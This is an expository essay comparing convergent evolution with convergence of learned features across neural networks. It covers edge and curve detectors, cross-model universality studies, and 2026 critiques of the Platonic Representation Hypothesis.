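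The camera eye is only one of several workable designs, though. Yoshida and Ogura (2011) point out in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* that other molluscs have compound eyes, pinhole eyes or eyes with mirrors. The laws of optics allow only a few designs, and something else has to explain which one a lineage evolves.

### Inherited parts

Some biologists reserve "convergence" for lineages that had become very different before they evolved the same trait, and speak of parallel evolution if the lineages were still similar. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) uses "convergence" for both because the two are so hard to tell apart. One difficulty is that a trait can be new at one level and inherited at another. Wings evolved separately in birds and bats, but both are modified forelimbs, which birds and bats inherited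 from a common ancestor.

The gene Pax6 helps start eye development in animals as different as mice and flies. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse version in parts of fruit flies where eyes don't normally grow, and extra eyes appeared there. This suggests that both animals inherited this genetic switch from a common ancestor. However, the extra eyes were compound fly eyes, not mouse eyes, so Pax6 doesn't determine what kind of eye develops. Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that Pax6 doesn't undermine the claim that camera eyes evolved independently, because it isn't responsible for the features that make them similar.

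Opsins, the proteins that detect light, are also inherited. Vertebrates and squid use opsins from different branches of one family, in different types of photoreceptor. Gavriouchkina and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor may already have had both types of photoreceptor, along with two groups of neurons. If so, vertebrates and squid evolved their eyes separately, but from some of the same inherited parts. Powell and Mariscal accept that if photoreceptors evolved only once, we can't tell whether they would evolve again. They claim only that complex eyes are likely once photoreceptors exist.

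It is harder to say how much of the machinery the eyes share. Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the gene products in an octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes. But cells need many of the same genes whether or not they are in an eye, so we need a baseline to interpret this figure, such as the overlap between an octopus eye and a vertebrate liver. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) examined non-visual tissues as well as eyes in three distantly related lineages of jellyfish and their kin that had evolved eyes separately. They found that most of the gene activity in the eyes was specific to one lineage.

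### The same changes in one protein

Bats and toothed whales, such as dolphins, evolved echolocation separately. They find their way by listening to echoes of their own calls, which requires very sensitive hearing at high frequencies. Prestin, a protein in certain cells of the inner ear, contributes to this sensitivity. It changes shape when the voltage changes, making the cells lengthen and shorten, which amplifies faint sounds. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, a review of bat senses, cites mouse experiments suggesting that prestin makes hearing about 100 times more sensitive.

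Biologists often reconstruct family trees from proteins, assuming that species with more similar proteins are closer relatives. A tree based on the hearing protein prestin wrongly groups together echolocating bats from two different branches, even though some of them are more closely related to fruit bats that don't echolocate. According to *A phylomedicine approach to understanding the evolution of auditory sensory perception*, prestin and several other hearing genes also place bats next to toothed whales. This is probably because some of the same changes occurred separately in both groups.

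This success led researchers to look for similar changes in the rest of the genome. According to *WGCCRR*, the first such search reported over 100 places that might have contributed to echolocation, but later analyses found no sign of convergence across the genome as a whole. With thousands of proteins to compare, some matches will occur by chance. Prestin has held up better, and laboratory experiments indicate that some of the shared changes affect how the protein works. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast* compared 14,509 proteins and paired each echolocating animal with a relative that doesn't echolocate, a fruit bat for the bat and a sheep for the dolphin. Prestin was again among the strongest candidates. A search for matching features among thousands in two networks needs a similar control.

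Bats and dolphins inherited prestin from the same early mammals, though, and it then changed in similar ways in each lineage. Ears with an eardrum are a better example of independent evolution. Powell and Mariscal note that these ears evolved more than 20 times in insects, and again in vertebrates by very different developmental routes. But the match is less exact, since the ears share a general structure rather than particular amino acids.

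### Would evolution repeat itself?

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought the result would be completely different and nothing like humans would evolve. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a deposit in Canada with fossils of strange animals from over 500 million years ago. Many of these lineages died out, and Gould argued that nobody could have predicted which would survive.

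Simon Conway Morris, who had become known for studying the same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. He believes natural selection keeps producing the same limited set of solutions, and that accidents of history make little difference in the long run. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points out that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of microbes, separately evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Members of both groups also adapted separately to extreme heat and salt.

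Powell and Mariscal think many critics of Gould refuted something he never claimed. Gould accepted that physical laws limit the general shape of organisms, and he expected related lineages to evolve similar traits independently. Crustaceans, for example, have repeatedly turned walking legs into feeding limbs, because they inherited a body plan that makes this easy. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition". Such repetition doesn't show that the same traits would evolve from a different body plan. Similarly, mimicry of ants has evolved more than 70 times, but it can evolve only where ants exist.

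A few good examples are therefore more useful than a long list. Powell and Mariscal judge an example by how specific the shared trait is, how little the lineages' inherited development contributed to it, and how common the conditions are that it depends on. Camera eyes meet all three criteria well, and Powell and Mariscal count them among the strongest cases against Gould, though not a decisive one. The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are a weaker case. They evolved similar body shapes for similar habitats on different islands, which Jonathan Losos and his colleagues took as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the lizards all started with nearly the same development.

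In a later review, Losos, Blount and Lenski give more weight to history. They note that woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and the aye-aye uses a long finger. They conclude that closely related lineages often evolve the same solution, and distant ones less reliably. The shared-bias explanation predicts the same pattern in networks.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

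Richard Lenski has been running a smaller, real version of Gould's thought experiment since 1988. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and fed them all a little glucose. The medium, which followed a recipe from 1950, also contained about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, so none of the populations could use this large supply of food.

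After about 31,000 generations, one population of *E. coli* began to use citrate. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that was active under those conditions. The bacteria grew poorly on citrate at first, but further changes improved their growth, and they became the majority after about 33,000 generations.

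The ability to use citrate could have come from a single rare accident that might have happened to any population at any time, or it could have required earlier mutations that only this population had. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart evolution from different points. If the trait came from a single rare accident, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce it. But Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. The replays started from 270 clones, and 13 of these produced citrate users, all from generation 20,000 or later. The branch that had originally evolved the trait did best, with 8 successes among 37 clones, compared with 4 among 152 in two other branches.

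*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) tested whether earlier mutations had made citrate increasingly useful by activating the citrate gene in bacteria from different periods. The change seemed to give even the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more then, so a rare citrate user would have been outcompeted. In 11 of 23 later clones the change was harmful, and in five of them it reduced fitness by over 20%. The trait could succeed only in a lineage where it was still useful, and only once glucose mutations no longer gave competitors such large advantages.

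According to the LTEE website, the other eleven populations still couldn't use citrate after 80,000 generations. This supports Gould, but the result may depend partly on the strain Lenski chose. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that this strain needs an extra mutation to make full use of citrate, while another common strain of *E. coli* doesn't.

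Conway Morris could point to the other changes in the flasks. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, and many acquired mutations in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. In another experiment, researchers moved bacteria from each population to a different sugar, maltose. The populations differed widely in how well they grew at first, but after 1,000 generations they had become much more alike. So the populations were most alike in how well they performed and least alike in their exact DNA. Similarly, the four image networks that Li and colleagues trained had almost identical accuracy, but many of their neurons had no good match.

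### What kind of kind is an eye?

Camera eyes pass Mill's test. If an animal has one, we can infer that damage to its lens will blur its vision and that a wider pupil will let in more light. But we need to know whether the animal is a vertebrate to infer whether it has a blind spot or which type of photoreceptor it uses. "Camera eye" and "vertebrate eye" are therefore both projectible, but for different properties. The first is a functional kind, whose members do the same job in a similar way, and the second is a historical kind, whose members share an ancestor.

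Convergence is evidence for functional kinds, but not for kinds based on descent. Dolphins and sharks are both streamlined because water resists movement, and an engineer could learn about drag from either. But it would be wrong to infer from their shape that dolphins have gills. So an image network that grouped whales with fish might have found a real functional kind, even though the grouping would be wrong as a classification by descent.

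The camera eye evolved repeatedly because of how light behaves, so its recurrence is no evidence about whether the things animals look at belong to natural kinds. Likewise, a feature may recur across networks because it is useful for processing images, whether or not the property it responds to marks a natural kind.

### From evolution to training

The comparison is most useful if we specify which parts of training correspond to which parts of evolution. Training loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the optimiser is the rule that adjusts the weights.

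| In evolution | In training | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training loss | Training calculates a useful change for every weight, while mutations arise whether or not they help |
| Inherited genes and development | Architecture and optimiser | Engineers can replace these or copy them from others |
| Habitat | Dataset | People choose the data and often label them |
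| Chance mutations | Starting weights and order of examples | One seed can fix both in advance |
| Frozen samples | Saved copies of a partly trained network | Researchers can restart networks much faster |

In this analogy, the realist wants networks to be like octopuses and people, which have similar eyes built from different machinery. Networks that share an architecture are more like the Caribbean lizards, and those that also share a dataset are like the bacteria in Lenski's flasks.

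Copying is the most serious problem with the comparison. Octopuses and fish evolved their lenses separately, but engineers read one another's papers and reuse one another's code. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 design traits that research groups supposedly invented independently at least three times. One is attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. The paper compares it to the camera eye. It treats about 20 major research groups as separate lineages and calculates that convergence per lineage is some 50,000 times more intense than in biology. The paper attributes this to directed search, but groups that exchange ideas and staff aren't separate lineages, and copying would also produce a high figure.

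One could avoid this problem by comparing networks with brains, which no engineer designed. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that evolution and gradient descent are so different that any similarity between their products must come from a shared constraint. This is a good reply to the objection that gradient descent produces the similarity, but a weaker reply to another objection the paper mentions, that brains and networks simply see similar images.

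The shared constraint might also be ease of learning. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the easiest features may dominate every system's representations, even if other features matter more to what the systems compute. Something similar happened in Lenski's flasks, where all twelve populations quickly got better at using glucose, but eleven never evolved the ability to use the much larger supply of citrate. A researcher who looked only for what the populations had in common would have concluded that glucose was the only food there.

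## Edge and curve detectors in vision networks

Most image networks that researchers have examined closely contain neurons that respond to edges, the lines in a picture where the brightness changes sharply. The brains of cats and monkeys contain such neurons too. Edge detectors are the best-known recurring feature, but they are weak evidence for realism, since they may recur only because edges describe pictures compactly. A "dog" feature is a better candidate for a natural kind, but whether a network learns one depends much more on its training pictures than it does for edge detectors.

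### What an edge detector computes

The simplest edge detector is a small grid of weights, called a filter:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by these weights and adds up the results. Suppose the pixels in the left and middle columns have a brightness of 10 and those in the right column have 90. Each row contributes 90 − 10 = 80, so the output is 240. If the top row is dark and the other two are bright, the left and right pixels in each row cancel out and the output is 0. Brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the output. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges, but not to horizontal ones or to the overall lighting. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it needs only one to detect vertical edges anywhere in the picture.

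The filters that networks learn are usually larger and smoother. Many resemble a Gabor function, which is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre. For a vertical edge, the weight at position $(x, y)$ is

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\sin(2\pi x/\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the filter and $\ell$ the width of its stripes. Rotating the function gives filters for other orientations.

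### Why sparse coding produces edges

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that such filters can arise without labels or an instruction to find edges. They took small patches from photographs of natural surroundings and searched for a dictionary of small images from which they could rebuild any patch using only a few entries. As with a sparse autoencoder, they penalized both poor reconstruction and how strongly each entry was used. Most of the entries were short stripes at various angles, resembling the patterns that excite certain neurons in the visual cortex of cats, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered decades earlier.

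A patch of 4 × 4 pixels with a value of −1 in the left half and 1 in the right half shows why. If each dictionary entry is a single pixel, rebuilding the patch takes 16 entries with strengths of size 1, for a total of 16. An entry shaped like the edge, with values of −¼ on the left and ¼ on the right so that its length is one, can rebuild the patch alone with a strength of 4. If the pictures showed only isolated dots, single pixels would give a smaller total.

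Edges are efficient because the photographs mostly show opaque objects with fairly even surfaces, so neighbouring pixels have similar brightness except at boundaries. A network can benefit from this without learning what any of the objects are.

### Curves and blurred backgrounds

Olah and colleagues studied more complex detectors in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. Its curve detectors respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. They come in families, with each member responding to the arc at a different angle. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with strong positive weights arranged along the arc.

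"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, a picture adjusted to excite one of the neurons as much as possible came to show a curve. Drawings of curves also excited the neuron, while straight lines and sharp corners did so only weakly. As a picture was rotated, the neuron's activity faded and that of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. A curve detector whose weights were set by hand, using the paper's account of how it works, behaved much like the original.

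High-low frequency detectors are less intuitive. They respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues think networks use them to find object boundaries, especially against a blurred background. Nobody had predicted this feature, so it is less likely than curve detectors to reflect the researchers' expectations.

The evidence that other networks have the same detectors is weaker than the evidence about what the detectors do in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found both types in several architectures and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, so the detectors are probably not a quirk of ImageNet. But they cautioned that these low-level features might turn out to be exceptions.

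Mice provide a more independent test because they don't learn to see from photographs, so shared training pictures can't explain a resemblance between their neurons and a network's features. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and trained a network to predict their responses. They used the network to create varied pictures that should excite a particular neuron, then showed the pictures to mice to check the predictions. Some neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view, next to a texture that could shift around in the other part. The line between the two parts tended to match boundaries where coarse and fine patterns meet, much as in a high-low frequency detector. Although the researchers found these patterns using an artificial network, the neurons in live mice could have failed to respond to them.

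### Matching neurons between networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) replaces comparison by eye with a calculation that matches neurons in networks that generate pictures to neurons in networks that analyse them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 pictures and gave them to an analysing network. Each neuron has a separate activation for each part of a picture, so they correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other across all positions and pictures. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. To find features common to a whole group of networks, they looked for generator neurons with such a partner in every analysing network. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained.

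The researchers' own results give reasons to doubt their suggestion that certain visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world". The shared concepts for ImageNet's pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, include the fish but also a person's head, a hand and a shirt, presumably because anglers like to pose with their catch. Six of the nine models in the paper had learned from ImageNet. In another example, matching neurons in two networks responded where a dog's tongue would usually be, although the dog's mouth hid its tongue. The neurons may have been responding to the surroundings of a tongue.

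The matching rule also always finds something. In any two networks, the most strongly correlated pair of neurons must pass, even if the correlation is weak. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks and found few matches. In trained vision and language models, they found that the number of matched neurons follows

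$$|R| = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many matched ones, so their share falls by half or more. The matched neurons also become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain harder to interpret.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by superposition. Important features get their own neurons, while each network mixes less important ones together differently. If so, two networks may share many features that comparing single neurons can't reveal, and the shrinking share of matched neurons doesn't show that larger networks have less in common.

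### What 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) study the activations of a whole layer instead of single neurons. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 pictures, 12 for each of 1,854 types of object. For each model, they measured how similar the second-to-last layer's activations were for every pair of pictures. They then summarised each model's similarities using 50 "dimensions". A dimension assigns each picture a number of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high values for food and low values for everything else. Two pictures are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions.

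To compare two models, they pair up the dimensions one to one so that the total match is as high as possible. The match between dimensions $u$ and $v$ is

$$s(u,v) = \frac{(u\cdot v)^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2\,\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if they have the same values up to scale. Unrelated dimensions also match to some extent, because none of their values are negative. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffle the pictures 1,000 times and take $a$, the match that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected match is $(s-a)/(1-a)$, or zero if that is negative. For instance, a match of 0.5 with an $a$ of 0.2 becomes 0.375. A dimension's universality is its average corrected match across the other 161 models.

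The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model with different random starting points typically gave 0.84.

People who looked at the top pictures for each dimension found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or food, rather than only by colour or texture. This evidence matters because Olah and colleagues' examples of recurring features were mainly low-level.

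Larger or more accurate models were no more universal than others. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet pictures, architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality. Models trained on ImageNet had about the same universality scores as similar models trained on a much larger version of it, and seven models with the same design but trained on different collections of web pictures had unusually similar scores.

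These results are weaker than they seem, partly because some comparisons involved only nine or ten models and could have missed sizeable effects. Two groups of models can also have the same average universality without agreeing with each other, as would happen if each half of the models agreed only among themselves. Mahner and colleagues partly addressed this problem for architecture by comparing each model only with models of other types, which left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. They don't report an equivalent test for training data, and more than half of their models were trained on ImageNet or its larger version.

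The training task did matter when Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes were more universal than those trained to judge depth or clean up noisy pictures. The most universal dimensions may therefore be partly a result of how often people train networks to classify things.

### Comparisons with monkeys and people

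Mahner and colleagues also used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had looked at the same pictures. This part of the brain helps monkeys recognise objects. Models with higher universality predicted its activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the activity better than the other half.

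The results for people were similar. In about 4.6 million trials, people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of their choices and the other half predicted 37%, where chance was 33%. Mahner and colleagues also compared nine models before and after extra training to match human judgments of similarity, and universality rose in eight of them.

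The macaque results are the strongest evidence against the shared-data explanation, since macaque brains did not learn from ImageNet. But macaques are primates with colour vision much like ours, and they looked at pictures of objects that people had chosen.

The extra training is harder to interpret. It could have increased universality by bringing the models closer to how the world is divided. But people built nearly all of the other models for tasks that people care about, so making any model more humanlike might bring it closer to the rest even if human categories were arbitrary. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their choice of models.

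### Changing the training data

If networks learn similar features because they share training data, the similarity should fall when the data differ. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested this by joining parts of different networks, a method now called stitching. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple layer trained to translate the activations. If the combined network still classifies pictures well, the early layers must supply the information the later layers use, in a form a simple translation can recover.

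Some of the networks were trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and others to recognise scenes in Places. The early layers were largely interchangeable, but joining the networks at a deeper layer reduced accuracy more, particularly when they were trained on different datasets. This is consistent with edges being useful for any photograph and later features depending more on the subject. However, joining networks this way, called stitching, doesn't require their features to match, because the translation between them can recombine features.

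Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that had the same design but learned from different subjects.

| Training pictures | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet) | 0.106 |

The face collection was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a shortage of pictures doesn't explain the low score. But all four networks were tested on pictures of objects, which put the network trained only on faces at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that a network needs suitable data to learn the universal dimensions, and both the realist and the shared-data explanations predict this.

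In 2025 Zeyu Michael Li and colleagues varied the overlap between datasets and between tasks. Models had more similar representations when their datasets or tasks overlapped more, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. Some of the agreement between existing models is therefore probably due to the data they share. Even models trained on datasets with no pictures in common could agree because both datasets reflect the same habits of photographers.

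### Can wider data correct for human selection?

Some critics of the realist explanation argue that no dataset is a neutral sample of the world. People decide what to photograph, stand where they have a good view, and put the subject in the middle. They design cameras to record the light they can see. On this view, networks converge on the world as people record it, and more photographs only make that record more detailed.

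The natural reply is to train the network on more varied data, such as satellite images, medical scans and microscope pictures as well as holiday photographs. These sources have different biases, and a bias that affects only one of them should matter less in the combined data. The critics answer that people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them, so the combined data is still selected by humans.

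The critics are right about this, but it matters how the selection affects the data. Sometimes it creates an association that hardly exists elsewhere, like the one between tench and shirts. A network that learned this association would make bad predictions about tench in a river, and pictures from an underwater camera would help correct it. In other cases, selection only limits what the data cover. Astronomers choose where to point their telescopes, but they don't create the stars they find. A network that learns only from pictures of mammals can still learn real divisions among mammals.

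Limited coverage can still mislead us if it hides a better way to divide things into kinds. For example, DNA sequences would reveal the ancestry of whales, but more photographs wouldn't. As with Perrin's methods, the most useful sources to add are those that could reveal a mistake. If every available source missed the same information, adding more of them wouldn't expose the gap.

### Is an edge a natural kind?

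Edges in pictures do badly on Mill's test because they have little in common beyond a change in brightness. An edge may come from the boundary of an object, a shadow, a painted line or a crease in a shirt. Object boundaries are a better candidate for a natural kind. If we know that a line is an object's boundary, we can infer that the surfaces on either side probably lie at different distances and may move separately. But an edge detector also responds to shadows and paint, so it doesn't track boundaries alone.

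Under the efficient-coding explanation, edge detectors still reflect something about the world. Edge filters are efficient only because the pictures have a certain structure, and they have that structure largely because the world contains solid, opaque things. The recurrence of edge detectors, like that of camera eyes, is evidence for a general fact about the world, but it isn't evidence that edges form a natural kind.

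### From edges to dogs

Evidence about edge detectors also doesn't carry over to dog detectors. Olshausen and Field needed only a few photographs to obtain edge filters, and what the photographs showed hardly mattered. The same method could not produce a dog detector from pictures of rocks and trees. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dogs' heads from many angles, but its training set, ImageNet, has over a hundred dog-breed categories. Training a network to distinguish them puts unusually strong pressure on it to develop dog features.

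Mahner and colleagues' results provide evidence that networks agree on high-level features, but suggest that they agree less than on low-level ones. Average universality was 0.377 in early layers and 0.196 in the second-to-last layer. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each layer's score depends on a different set of dimensions, but the stitching experiments also suggest less agreement in later layers.

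A dog feature would nevertheless be much better evidence for a natural kind than an edge detector. Dogs share an ancestry, an anatomy and many diseases that photographs don't show, so the category "dog" easily passes Mill's test. The realist's strongest evidence of recurrence therefore concerns features that are poor candidates for tracking natural kinds.

Researchers may also overestimate how similar networks are by reporting the features that are easiest to interpret. Curve detectors are easier to recognise and describe than the neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and it would be surprising to find that same mixture in another network. Matching single neurons across networks can introduce the same bias, because it favours features that have a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues openly reported neurons with mixed responses, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate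 how common either type is.

Mahner and colleagues did better by scoring all 8,100 dimensions in their 162 models, including those nobody could interpret. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions described the model's similarities. The universal dimensions were no more important than the others, so a list of shared features would leave out much of how each network organizes images.

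## Image models and text models that arrange the world alike

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from photographs, so they may agree partly because photographers everywhere have similar habits. If a language model trained only on text places a description of a wolf close to one of a husky and far from one of a lorry, and an image model does the same with pictures, shared photographs can't explain the agreement. Such comparisons are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim by Huh and colleagues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In 2026 four groups of researchers re-examined the evidence. They all found that image and text models have something in common, but they disagree about what it is and whether it grows as models improve.

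### The original comparison

Huh and colleagues took 78 image models that differed in architecture, training task and data, and grouped them by how well they performed on a standard collection of visual tasks. They then used mKNN on photographs of scenes to measure how similar the models in each group were, and found that the better models were more alike. Mahner and colleagues later found no such pattern in their 162 models, but they compared each model with all the others, while Huh and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Both results may be right, since strong models could resemble one another without resembling weak ones.

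An image model and a language model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The image model processed the pictures and the language model processed the captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the image model's representation, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in the language model's. The score is the share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten nearest captions, averaged over all the pairs.

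Better image models and language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions or labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. That would be expected if larger models improve at everything. The highest score was only about 0.16, so the two models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

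Two of their other results are evidence about where the agreement comes from. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, agreed more with language models than the other image models did, and it agreed less after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. Longer captions also raised the scores, so the score of 0.16 may be below 1 partly because a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

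### What unrelated networks would score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what the scores would be if the two models had nothing in common. For mKNN, the chance baseline is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ pairs, regardless of the size of the networks. With $k = 10$, this is 10/1,023, or 0.0098, for 1,024 pairs, and about 0.00001 for a million.

CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of neurons in a layer and $n$ is the number of pictures. In a space with far more dimensions than there are pictures, unrelated points lie at nearly right angles to one another, so each picture resembles only itself. This happens in both networks, and the match raises their CKA score. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the wider models had a considerable advantage.

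Deeper models have an advantage too. Nobody knows which layers should correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. A model with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of an unusually high score, there would be a 98% chance of at least one. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it still grows with depth. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores could rise even if their representations were no more alike.

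Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects using what they call null calibration. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, compared all the layers again and took the highest score. As in Mahner and colleagues' correction, they took the threshold $c$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled each score $s$ to $(s-c)/(1-c)$.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only nearby pictures also showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which pictures were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are near each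 other, and they regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

### Fifteen million pictures

Among only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models might pick the same one just because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections: a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of pictures and text from the web.

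With more items to choose from, both models found closer matches, but they found different ones from each other. For a photograph of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

| Pairs to choose from | Chance level | Score | Shared neighbours out of ten | Score divided by chance |
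|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0098 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 14 |
| 15 million | 0.00000067 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 12,000 |

The source of the pictures changed along with their number, but the change of source doesn't fully explain the drop, because the score also fell sharply with the million pairs from Wikipedia. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in a large collection. These figures are a more realistic standard than 1 for judging how well an image model and a language model agree.

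If $k$ grows with the collection, so that it is always 1% of it, the score for images and text stays about the same. The original comparison also used about 1%, with $k = 10$ in a collection of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share a coarse arrangement of the world but not a fine one. In the collection of a million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at $k = 10$, but they did when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

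Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models, using the same 1,024 pairs. It continued to some extent when they measured ability by common-sense questions or text prediction. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models scored higher but didn't agree more with DINOv2. Using a fixed image model might limit how far agreement can rise, although the result was similar with all four sizes of DINOv2. No one yet knows what would happen if image models improved at the same time.

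### Far above chance and far from convergence

Relative to chance, agreement increased in the larger collection, from 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. (Koepke and colleagues give the second figure as about 800, which results from using the chance level for a million pairs.) A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could argue that a score so far above chance is impressive even if the score itself is small.

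An artificial example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that two models sort pictures into the same 100 equal groups but arrange the pictures within each group at random. With 1,100 pictures, each picture has ten companions in its group. Those ten are the nearest pictures to it in both models, so the score is 1. With 1.1 million pictures, each has 10,999 companions. The ten nearest are a separate random selection in each model, and the score falls to about 0.0009. Both scores are roughly 100 times the chance level, because the models share 100 groups. The ratio reflects how finely the shared groups divide the collection, and it can be very large even if the models don't agree at all within a group. If two models had converged on the same representation, their score would stay near 1 however many pictures we added.

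In this example the ratio hardly changes, whereas the real ratio rose nearly a thousandfold. But most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same photograph cropped by a few pixels. Two models can match near-duplicates without having much else in common, so the rise may not mean that image and text models also share some much finer distinctions.

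Short captions could still explain the lack of finer agreement, since they may leave out details such as a pose. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of ImageNet pictures, up to 500 words long, written by Google's Gemini model. They measured the distance between every pair of pictures in each model and calculated how closely the two models' rankings of those distances agreed. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, the agreement between an image model and a language model was only 51–58% of that between two image models.

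Another of their results fits less well with the idea that the models agree on categories and differ within them. When they compared only pictures from the same ImageNet class, agreement between image and text models was 77–85% of the level for two image models. When they replaced each class with its average, agreement between image and text models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Relative to the agreement among image models, then, image and text models agreed about as well within classes as between them. "Coarse" may describe the neighbour scores better than these results.

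### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers the whole arrangement and measures distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' conclusion about local agreement doesn't separate these two differences. The trend in CKA may have disappeared because CKA measures distances, not because it covers the whole arrangement.

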